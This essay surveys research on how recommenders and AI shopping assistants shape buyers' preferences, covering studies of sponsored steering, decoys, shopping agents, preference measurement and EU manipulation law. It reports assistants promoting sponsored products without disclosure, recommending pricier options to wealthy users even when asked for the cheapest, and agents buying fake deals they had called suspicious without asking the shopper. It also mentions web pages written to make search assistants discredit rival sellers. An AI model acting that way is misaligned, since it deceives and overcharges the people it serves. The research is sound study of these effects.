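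The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies to this kind of request, one found undisclosed sponsorship in 5% of them and the other two in about a third. The models also disagreed on the simpler question of how many replies recommended the sponsored flight, with estimates from 47% to 71%. Comparisons that use a single judge, such as the one between rich and poor customers, are more reliable than any one percentage.

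### Steering without instructions

The promotion in both sets of experiments began with an instruction. Two other projects tested ordinary assistants that had none.

Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describe a laboratory experiment with 265 people. Each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. Some used standard online search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. All three groups with an assistant spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering version, at just over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The items people bought had similar Amazon ratings in every group.

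Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the choice of products. Amazon's search tends to put best-sellers first, while the assistants favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. People who used an assistant found the task harder and reported less trust, so greater trust can't explain the increase. The article does not give the increases for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, the figures that matter most here, or their margins of error. Star ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality, so some buyers may have got a better shirt for the extra money.

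Assistants can also steer buyers according to their wealth without being told to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and email inboxes of 32 invented people, then asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The people differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, but they made identical requests and the models searched the same 200 options. The instructions did not mention steering, yet eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthy. The average price gap between recommendations to rich and poor was $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance with Claude Opus 4.8, and $107 and $191 with GPT-5.

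Ordinary personalisation could explain much of this, but not the price gaps that remained when people asked for the cheapest flight. Rich people do buy more expensive seats, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that some would prefer the options they got. But when asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy people and $128 to poor ones, though the cheapest on the list cost $91. Each recommendation was a set of five flights, so the five cheapest would have averaged more than $91, but they would have been the same for everyone. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly followed the request, with gaps of about $20.

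Even without a profile stating the person's wealth, the models inferred enough from messages about money in the inbox to keep about a third of the flight gap. Reading less of the inbox could even widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open just two emails, compared with $59 when it could read everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and the two emails it opened were nearly always the financial ones. Blocking the financial information removed most of the gap, while blocking other information, such as the person's job, usually left it in place and sometimes widened it.

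All these people were invented, and each made a single request. OpenAI said the tested version of ChatGPT differs from its shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. If deployed assistants do behave this way, most of the new laws on personal pricing won't cover them, because the assistants change only which products they show, as with the new parent's thermometers.

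### From instructions to training

The book and flight experiments tested whether models can promote a product and whether they comply when a company asks them to. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on sales, so they don't show what such training would produce.

There is reason to expect that it would find similar tactics, because a language model controls far more of the framing than a re-ranker does, and its effects are much easier to detect than a decoy's. In the earlier example, a shop needed about 91,000 visitors per slate to detect a weak decoy. By the same standards, it needs only about 29 conversations with each assistant to tell a promotional one from a neutral one, given rates of 61.2% and 26.8%. A company that tried a few sets of instructions and kept the one that sold the most sponsored goods could end up with a heavily persuasive assistant within a day, without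 training a model.

Training could go further by rewarding individual replies. If conversations with more hedging about rival products end in more sales, reinforcement learning on sales would make hedging more frequent, whether or not anyone asked for it. It might also produce wording that no instruction would. But the result depends on the metric, as it does for other recommenders. Rewarding any sale equally would not encourage an assistant to disparage one product in favour of another that earns the same. If the metric subtracted returns or counted repeat customers, overselling would reduce the reward. In the book experiments, some readers thought less of their choice once they learned how the assistant had worked, so a shop could also lose customers' trust if its methods were exposed.

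The ordinary assistants that favoured famous brands and the presumed tastes of richer customers most likely acquired those tendencies from their training text and from training on people's approval of their answers. This is evidence that steering can arise without a commercial metric, but it doesn't show what a commercial metric would add.

Advertising gives companies a reason to find out whether AI assistants can shape buyers' preferences. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertisements to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Retailers also have their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, and earn money from the products those assistants help sell.

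The important question for these products is whether payment may affect what the assistant writes. An advertisement in a separate box resembles the placement groups in the book experiments, where sponsorship barely changed people's choices. If the assistant's instructions reflect the sponsor's interests, the persuasion groups are the better comparison, and adding a label would do little to help readers choose independently. Disclosure also matters legally. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without revealing that payment affected it, and an assistant that leaves out a sponsorship could easily do this.

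### When an agent makes the purchase

An AI agent is a language model that can search a site and buy things by itself. It can read every listing without getting tired, but framing still affects its choices, so a shopper doesn't escape framing by handing over the whole decision. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents on a realistic shopping site and found that order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages strongly influenced what the agents chose. People were far less sensitive to the same signals.

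In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure such effects in money. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but add one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. Throughout, they switch the order of the products to cancel out any effect of position. The price increase measures how much the added sentence is worth to a seller. The table gives the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

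| Sentence added | Extra price it offset |
|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
| Number one best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's listing: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17. That needn't be a mistake, because a product that many people bought or that experts recommend may well be better. GPT-4o also distinguished relevant experts from irrelevant ones, since a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. But the whole 22.3% in the last row is a framing effect, because saying that nine buyers in ten keep a product is the same as saying that one in ten returns it.

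Other models had different weaknesses. The wording about returns had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B and almost none on GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet usually avoided a product whose listing claimed that few were left, while GPT-4o preferred it when prices were equal. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the promoted products at more than twice the price, but mostly because price had little effect on its choices. A seller who wants to exploit shopping agents would have to know which model each one uses, and a buyer can't assume that a test of one model applies to another. The tests used only six pairs of headphones and six coffee machines, so the percentages are rough.

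Position also affects agents. GPT-4o chose the first of the two products 56% of the time, and around 65% when the added sentences gave it little useful information. Buecheler and colleagues put the value of the first position at 3.2% or less for models that respond strongly to price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling agents to disregard position changed the effect by different amounts in different models but did not eliminate it, and that also telling the agents to prioritize price only reduced it.

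There is less evidence on decoys. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites work by Itzhak and colleagues in which language models trained to follow instructions showed the decoy effect. It calls this consistent with shifts of 20% to 30% in human choices, much more than the 9 points in the original experiments or the 1% for wine. Agents meet several conditions under which people show the effect. They usually receive products as text and numbers, the format in which Frederick's team found the effect most often, and they don't scroll past the decoy. But an agent with a clear rule, such as choosing the lowest price for a given rating, doesn't need a reason to prefer the target. A simple way to measure the effect would be to add and remove a dominated flight in an agent's search results, as Rafai and colleagues did for travellers.

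Discount labels have had one informal test, a practitioner's experiment published by Search Engine Journal in November 2026. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents 6,156 times, each time choosing from a set of ten invented listings, most of which had a single advantage over the others. In the 2,915 purchases from sets without a fake deal, the listing with the best rating won 78% of the time, the one with a lower price won 16%, and the one with a crossed-out "was" price won once. The label always had to compete with a better rating and a real saving, so this result doesn't mean that agents are immune to such labels. Buecheler and colleagues' method, which uses two otherwise equal products, would detect smaller effects.

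False numbers often fooled the same agents. On half of the trips, one listing had a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a quarter of the usual price or less, such as a $6 candle beside others at $24 to $40. The models bought the fake 37% of the time overall, and 65% when it was listed first. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, whereas Claude Haiku did on 60% of its trips. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models could send the shopper questions before paying, but they never sent one about a deal they had called suspicious.

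An agent can also miss the best price because it doesn't look up all the relevant information. Market Business News describes a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who made eight models request each piece of product information separately. With a vaguely worded goal and free information, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight in 89% of sessions. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, they often didn't request the package weight, and the figure fell to 29%. With a precise goal, it fell only from 94% to 83%. Real assistants don't pay $10 for each piece of information, but they have limited time and computing, and they could miss a fee that appears only at checkout, much as StubHub's customers did.

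Sellers can write for agents much as they write for search engines. Buecheler and colleagues took the one of nine candidate sentences that had offset the highest price, tested it again, and found it worth 13 percentage points more than the average of the nine. They also cite experiments in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its rivals'. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more did, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often, which left all the sellers worse off.

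Delegation also makes purchases a less reliable guide to a shopper's preferences. If a GPT-4o agent buys the more expensive headphones because their listing makes a claim about 9 in 10 buyers, the shopper's preferences haven't changed, and she may never see the claim. But the shop's log will suggest that she likes expensive headphones. A recommender trained on that log would partly learn the agent's habits and treat them as her preferences.

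### What a shopper can ask for

Maier and colleagues tested whether customers can protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. They gave ten models with public weights and two OpenAI models the choice between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten public models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
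| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best, but it asks for both a table and the cheapest flight, and most of its success probably comes from asking for the cheapest flight. That instruction alone cut the public models' rate of recommending the sponsored flight to 2.4%. The table seems to have helped some models, since GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time without it and never with it. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the instruction to choose by price, so their results don't fully support their title.

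Asking for the cheapest option works when price is what matters and the model has all the prices. It wouldn't have helped the readers choosing a novel. A table can include only the products the assistant has retrieved. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wealthy people expensive flights even when they asked for the cheapest. Setting a maximum price in dollars was more reliable and nearly closed the gap between rich and poor for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wadi and Ma's results also favour precise requests, because a shopper who asks for the lowest price per kilogram tells the agent which facts to fetch.

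The company can change its own instructions to the assistant, but the results are mixed. In Maier and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interest lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while a customer's request for a table lowered it to zero. Wu and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction often raised the rate for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to above 90%. A company that wants neutral advice would do better to leave the sponsors out of the instructions.

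Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit how far sponsored assistants can steer shoppers, as Kayak and others did with airlines when fares became hard to compare. Such sites would let a shopper check an assistant's pick in seconds, but they also have conflicts of interest, since payments from sellers affect some of Kayak's rankings.

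## Telling existing preferences from preferences the system shaped

Suppose an online shop sells two kettles. Kettle A costs $60 and is rated 4.6 out of 5, while kettle B costs $40 and is rated 4.1. The shop's model predicts that 55% of buyers will choose A, and 55% do. All of these buyers may have wanted A before they arrived and would have picked it from any page, or far fewer may have wanted it and the page pushed the others towards it. The sales log is identical in both cases. The model's accuracy is too, because a model that has learned how the page affects buyers can predict their choices equally well whether or not the page changed them.

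More sales data from the same page would make the 55% figure more precise without showing how much of it is due to the page. Pages differ in practice, but a recommender picks them to suit the customer. If it shows a page that favours A mostly to people who have bought expensive appliances before, A will sell better from that page even if the page has no effect.

### Recording the frame

*(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) describes a choice by both the set of options and the frame, whereas economists usually describe it by the set of options alone. The paper sets out what an observer loses by ignoring the frame. It counts information as part of the frame only if that information is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

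In one of their examples, a buyer has a fixed value for each product and multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product. Say she values kettle A at 3 and kettle B at 2. After one advertisement for each she buys A, but after one for A and two for B she buys B. Someone who sees only that she sometimes buys A and sometimes B can't tell which she values more. If they also count the advertisements, they can eventually work out that she buys B only when it has more than one and a half times as many as A.

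Even consistent choices can mislead an observer about what a person likes. Salant and Rubinstein consider a person who looks only at the first few items in some order of attention and picks the one she likes best. If an observer doesn't know how many items she looked at, he can rank one item above another only when it is both easier to notice and better liked. Attention and taste affect that ranking in the same way, so he can't tell them apart. On a shopping site, the recommender largely sets the order of attention, so part of what looks like a customer's taste may reflect the site's ranking.

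Another of their buyers takes the first item that is good enough. Her choices suggest that she is indifferent among all the acceptable items, though she would be better off if the best one came first.

Deciding what counts as a frame takes judgement, since a decoy that teaches people what a good kettle costs is partly information.

### Choices that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for judging which option is better for a person when framing reverses her choices. The rule counts x as better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available.

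A traveller who books the $543 flight from a screen with two flights and the $951 flight from a screen with three has chosen each over the other once, so the rule cannot rank one above the other. It does rank both above the $990 Featured flight, which she never books. The rule therefore cannot establish whether the decoy made her better or worse off.

The rule's main attraction is that it never overrules a choice that counts as evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property settles more comparisons. It also never ranks options in a circle. For prices, it produces a range in which the answer is ambiguous. If an anchor can move the most a buyer will pay for a kettle anywhere between $50 and $70, the rule implies that she is better off buying it at $45 and better off without it at $75, but $60 falls in the ambiguous range. The range narrows as the anchor weakens,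 and if framing effects are small enough, the rule gives nearly the same answers as ordinary revealed preference.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule works poorly when a company tests thousands of pages. If a single layout reverses a buyer's choice, the rule no longer counts her as preferring one product to the other, however often she chose it under other layouts. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard some choices, but want an objective reason for doing so. The main reason they propose is evidence that the person misunderstood her options because she overlooked something, forgot it or misjudged its consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit, since they know that traffic comes from the right but fail to look that way.

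Under this test, an economist can discard a StubHub user's choice of seat if the user didn't know about the fee when choosing, but has no such reason to discard the choice of a shopper who saw a decoy.

Bernheim and Rangel are more wary of inferring preferences from what a person usually picks. They object that anyone can make a condition count for more by adding variations of it, and that people may choose best under a rare condition. The problem is worse in a shop, because the seller decides which conditions are common. If the seller shows a decoy that favors A on nine pages in ten, a buyer swayed by decoys will usually pick A. Counting only choices between two options would exclude decoys, but those choices can be circular, with a person picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

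### Two decoys and one population

Goldin and Reck learn more about preferences by comparing groups, and their method needs only one choice from each person (*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, 2018 working paper; revised version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020).

Suppose the kettle shop randomly sends each buyer to one of two pages. One page adds a decoy for A, which costs $65 and has a rating of 4.4. The other adds a decoy for B, which costs $50 and has a rating of 4.0. Nobody buys either decoy. 55% of buyers choose A when they see the decoy for A, and 35% choose A when they see the decoy for B.

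We assume for now that each decoy only pushes people towards its target. Then the 35% of buyers who choose A when B's decoy is on the page would also choose A when A's decoy is there. Likewise, the 45% who choose B beside A's decoy would also choose B beside B's decoy. The other 20% choose whichever product has its decoy on the page.

| Type of buyer | Share | Beside A's decoy | Beside B's decoy |
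|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 35% | A | A |
| Always chooses B | 45% | B | B |
| Follows the decoy | 20% | A | B |
| Total choosing A | – | 55% | 35% |

Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option in both frames have chosen what they prefer. Of these consistent buyers, the share who prefer A is

L / (L + 1 − H) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45) = 43.75%

where H is A's share with its own decoy and L is its share with B's. The experiment doesn't reveal what the other 20% prefer. If none of them prefers A, 35% of all buyers do, and if they all do, 55% do.

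A log from the first page alone shows 55%, the top of that range, which is correct only if everyone who follows the decoy prefers A. Pooling the two pages gives 45%, but that doesn't measure preference either, because it counts half the followers as preferring each kettle, which pulls the result towards 50%.

Decoys may not push everyone the same way, since some of the laboratory studies found that a decoy put people off the product it resembled. Suppose 5% of buyers are contrary in this way, choosing B when shown A's decoy and A when shown B's. In the data they look like consistent buyers. The true shares are then 30% who always choose A, 40% who always choose B, 25% who follow the decoy and 5% who go against it, and the share of all buyers who prefer A could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. If the shop has no idea how many buyers are contrary, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. The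 conclusion about consistent buyers is less affected, because at most 43.75% of them prefer A however many contrary buyers there are.

People whose choices follow the framing may not have the same preferences as everyone else. Goldin and Reck applied their method to company pension plans and found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Shoppers who follow a decoy may also differ from other shoppers, since they probably care less which kettle they get.

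One way to learn about followers is to change how easily a frame sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure. This suits decoys, because Crosetto and Gaudeul found that people corrected some of their early choices when they had more time. Suppose the figures above come from a sale with a countdown clock. Without the clock, 50% of buyers choose A when A's decoy is shown, and 36% choose A when B's decoy is shown. So 36% always choose A, 50% always choose B and 14% follow the decoy. Removing the clock made 6% of buyers consistent, and five-sixths of them chose B. If the remaining 14% are like them, about 38% of all buyers prefer A, compared with 43.75% of those who were consistent with the clock running.

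Goldin and Reck acknowledge that all these estimates fail if the same bias affects choices on both pages. For instance, if A comes first on both, some of the 35% who always choose it may do so because of its position.

### Practical tests

A shop can run this kind of experiment at little cost by randomising its slates. With 1,000 buyers on each page, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about four points. If changing the decoy moved only one buyer in 100, closer to the effect that Devine and colleagues found for wine, the shop would need about 39,000 buyers per page to detect it reliably. But if decoys move buyers in only one direction, an effect that small would mean that the ordinary log is nearly right about these two kettles. The shop can't use random slates to learn about frames it doesn't vary, or to identify which buyers followed the decoy. Showing each person both pages could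 identify them, but people may repeat their first answer, as Huber's students seem to have done.

A company can look for slower effects by keeping a random group of customers away from its personalised recommender for several months, much as in the fine-tea test, and then showing everyone the same page. But the recommender still influences this holdout group indirectly, because its members see some list, often of bestsellers, and the recommender affects what sells best. People who disliked their recommendations may also have left before the final comparison, which would make customers seem to like the recommender more than they did.

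Single-item ratings avoid decoys because the person judges each kettle with nothing beside it. Zhu and colleagues measured their simulated users' initial preferences this way. With real people, the shop has to hide its own predicted ratings, which would act as anchors. It also has to collect ratings early, since a year of recommendations may already have influenced them.

Another test is to tell buyers what the frame was and let them choose again. If a buyer switches from A to B after the shop explains that the $65 kettle makes A look like a bargain, the decoy was probably part of her reason for choosing A. But she may also switch because she resents the shop, or stay with A because she doesn't want to admit that a trick worked. Annoyance may also partly explain why fewer readers in the Princeton experiments kept their books once they knew about the manipulation. A shop could estimate the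 effect of annoyance by giving the same general warning about sales tactics to people who had seen no decoy.

Returns and repeat purchases have the advantage that people make them with the product in hand and the original page out of sight. Salant and Siegel (2018) argue in *Contracts with Framing* that a frame's effect is likely to be temporary, because buyers see it only at the point of sale and irrelevant or infrequent influences fade sooner. A buyer who chose A because of the decoy should then come to see it as she would have without one. But she will return it only if doing so seems worth the trouble. If she values B $5 more than A but would pay $10 to avoid the trouble of a return, she keeps A and the shop counts her as satisfied. Repeat purchases take no extra effort, but people seldom buy a second kettle, and they tend to buy frequent purchases, such as tea, from the same page with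 the same frame.

Finally, a shop can ask customers which of their desires they want to act on. Someone may want the latest gadget and also want to stop wanting gadgets. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that recommenders frustrate such desires by relying on uninformative behavioural signals, and that people would be freer to be themselves if they could control their recommender and see its reasons. It is mainly about social media, but a shop could easily let customers ask to see fewer gadgets.

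If she asks for fewer and still clicks on every one she sees, her clicks are poor evidence of what she wants on reflection. Her stated wish isn't a perfect guide either, because people describe themselves more flatteringly than they behave, and most have no second-order desire about kettles. Asking the question can also create the answer, as in Brown's example of a lawyer who recognises that she would rather be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that such choices about choices can settle a conflict, because they can also conflict with each other.

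### When people act against their own wishes

Even a recommender designed only to make its users happy could get their preferences wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. Refilling the bowl might please the guest, but it might make things worse for a guest who hoped the host would move it out of reach, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

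Kleinberg and colleagues model a person on a media site as two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 is patient and decides whether to visit the site and, when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1, whether to stay. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to a person's system 2 while it remains interested, and the time spent on the item would be worth 1 elsewhere. System 2 is still interested after each item with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps her going with probability p each time, so she consumes p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. She gains 1 from each wanted item and loses 1 from each unwanted one.

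| Site | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.92 | 0.50 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 6 items to 14, but one makes the visit a waste of time while the other triples its value. Average session length alone can't distinguish them. In the tempting version, system 2 should stop visiting once it recognises what a visit involves. The model therefore explains how engagement can climb steadily until some of the heaviest users quit. It also suggests watching deliberate decisions, such as whether to visit at all, more closely than decisions within a session. Kleinberg and colleagues add that small amounts of data other than behaviour on the site can help a platform learn what kind of content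 it has.

Their model is about media, and buying a kettle takes more deliberation than watching one more video. The model fits impulse purchases better, as when a shopper comes for tea and buys six other things. It also assumes that deliberate decisions reflect people's preferences better than impulsive ones, which choices alone can't establish. Bernheim and Rangel point out that someone could just as well trust the impulsive decision, on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

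### Preferences that people construct while choosing

All these tests are meant to detect a preference that existed before the frame, but psychologists have long suspected that there often isn't one. In experiments from the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had looked up a stored value for each bet, their choices and prices should have agreed. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the preference they construct depends on the question. Kanwal and Tran conclude from this that measuring a preference also influences it.

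Buyers' preferences may depend on whether a recommender shows products alone or side by side. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and an intact cover, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

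People evaluate the dictionaries separately in single-item ratings and together in a slate. Different answers don't show that the slate manipulated anyone, because seeing both dictionaries helped people notice the difference in entries, which they probably care about. But the buyer will take home only one, and if she never compares it with another, the torn cover may bother her more than the extra entries please her. A 2023 replication of three of Hsee's later experiments confirmed that people often favour the lesser option when they judge the options separately, but found less consistent evidence that they prefer the better one when they see both.

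Removing the decoy isn't enough to show what people wanted before they saw the page. The two-kettle page is simpler than the three-kettle one, but it still has an order, prices and photographs, and it makes some comparisons easier than others.

### Sugden's objection and two replies

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to what they call preference purification, in which economists strip away a person's errors and treat whatever remains as her true preferences. They argue that economists who do this imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown such an agent exists. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first, in which case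 there is no error to correct.

This objection applies to Goldin and Reck's 35% to 55% range, which assumes that every buyer prefers one of the kettles, including those who follow the decoy. If those who follow it have no such preference, the range doesn't measure anything. Goldin and Reck accept that a reader who takes this view should go no further than the 43.75% figure. The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, because they define welfare by choices and don't claim to uncover anything beneath them. It still applies when they discard choices as mistaken, though discarding a choice made on a false price requires only knowing that the price was false.

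Sugden would judge markets by the opportunities they give people to get what they want at the time, whether or not their wants are stable. By that standard, a decoy seems harmless, since both kettles remain on sale at the same prices. A fee revealed late in the purchase is harmful because it hides the full price, and so is a ranking that puts the cheaper kettle where nobody will find it. The standard works less well when the seller has deliberately produced the want, which is the main worry about recommenders.

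One reply is to give up on a neutral frame and compare several. Suppose the shop ends the holdout test by sending both groups of customers to the pages with the two decoys. In the holdout group, 55% choose A beside A's decoy and 35% choose it beside B's, as before. In the group that spent six months with the recommender, the shares are 60% and 42%. If each decoy moves customers only toward the product it is meant to favor, 42% of the recommender group always choose A, compared with 35% of the holdout group, and 40% always choose B, compared with 45%. Neither page is neutral, but the recommender's effect appears on both, so neither decoy can explain it. A shop could pick the frames on which its recommender's effect looks smallest, so an outsider should choose them, or the shop should commit to them in advance.

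The other reply is to judge how a preference changed instead of what it was before. A person who came to like fine tea by tasting several kinds has little reason to object to the change, but she would have reason to if an assistant had caused it by hiding complaints about the tea. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system's influence on a person's preferences should be coherent over time, have her endorsement on reflection, rest on good evidence, stay within limits on manipulation, and leave her more able to decide for herself. These criteria are sensible, but they still need ways to be measured.

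*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a standard for political opinions. In these polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. For the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models, most of them about policy and a control group about travel. Across 65 proposals, the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. But opinions had become less spread out in the polls, while they became slightly more spread out after conversations with the models, though not clearly more than in the control group.

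A shop could use the same approach by asking some buyers to read independent tests and talk to owners before choosing. If that lowers A's share from 45% to 40%, while the shop's assistant raises it to 60%, there is reason to suspect that the assistant is steering buyers. Matching results would be weaker evidence in the assistant's favour, because a model may reach the same result in a very different way, as Hewitt and colleagues concede. The approach also works better for kettles than for novels or perfume, because expert evidence can't establish which novel or perfume a buyer should like.

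### The European rules on manipulation

European Union law has to draw these distinctions. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all but small online platforms since February 2024, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not harm results.

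The word "otherwise" in the AI Act is hard to apply because it needs a baseline. Suppose 45% of buyers choose kettle A from a page without decoys. A's decoy changed the decisions of 10 buyers in 100 compared with that page, and of 20 in 100 compared with the page that has B's decoy. A regulator can reasonably use the page without decoys as its baseline, but Hsee's results are a reminder that this is a convention, not a measurement of what people really wanted. The regulator also couldn't identify which 10 buyers were affected, but this is less of an obstacle because the AI Act covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as a person's.

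Both laws also refer to informed decisions, so they are partly standards for how a buyer decides. An assistant that hides a sponsorship or leaves out a price impairs an informed decision on almost any view, and a regulator can show this without knowing what the buyer would have preferred. A decoy leaves the buyer fully informed, so a regulator would have to show manipulation, which is much harder to define. The AI Act's test also includes significant harm, and paying $20 more for a better kettle is unlikely to qualify. The Act's recitals say that common and legitimate commercial practices shouldn't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. It is also unclear whether a re-ranker that learned to use decoys from profit data does so "purposefully".

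Article 25 is narrower in shopping than its wording suggests. It applies to platforms such as marketplaces, not to a retailer that sells only its own stock, and it excludes practices that the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive uses nearly the same test of material distortion, applied to the average consumer. In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a lender that had offered loans and insurance as a package. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but held that framing two products as one offer isn't unfair in all circumstances, so national courts have to judge each frame on its facts.

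In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined X, the social network, €120 million, partly for a breach of Article 25. X had let people buy the blue check mark that used to signify a verified account, and the Commission could show that this was deceptive without establishing a baseline of what any user would otherwise have chosen.
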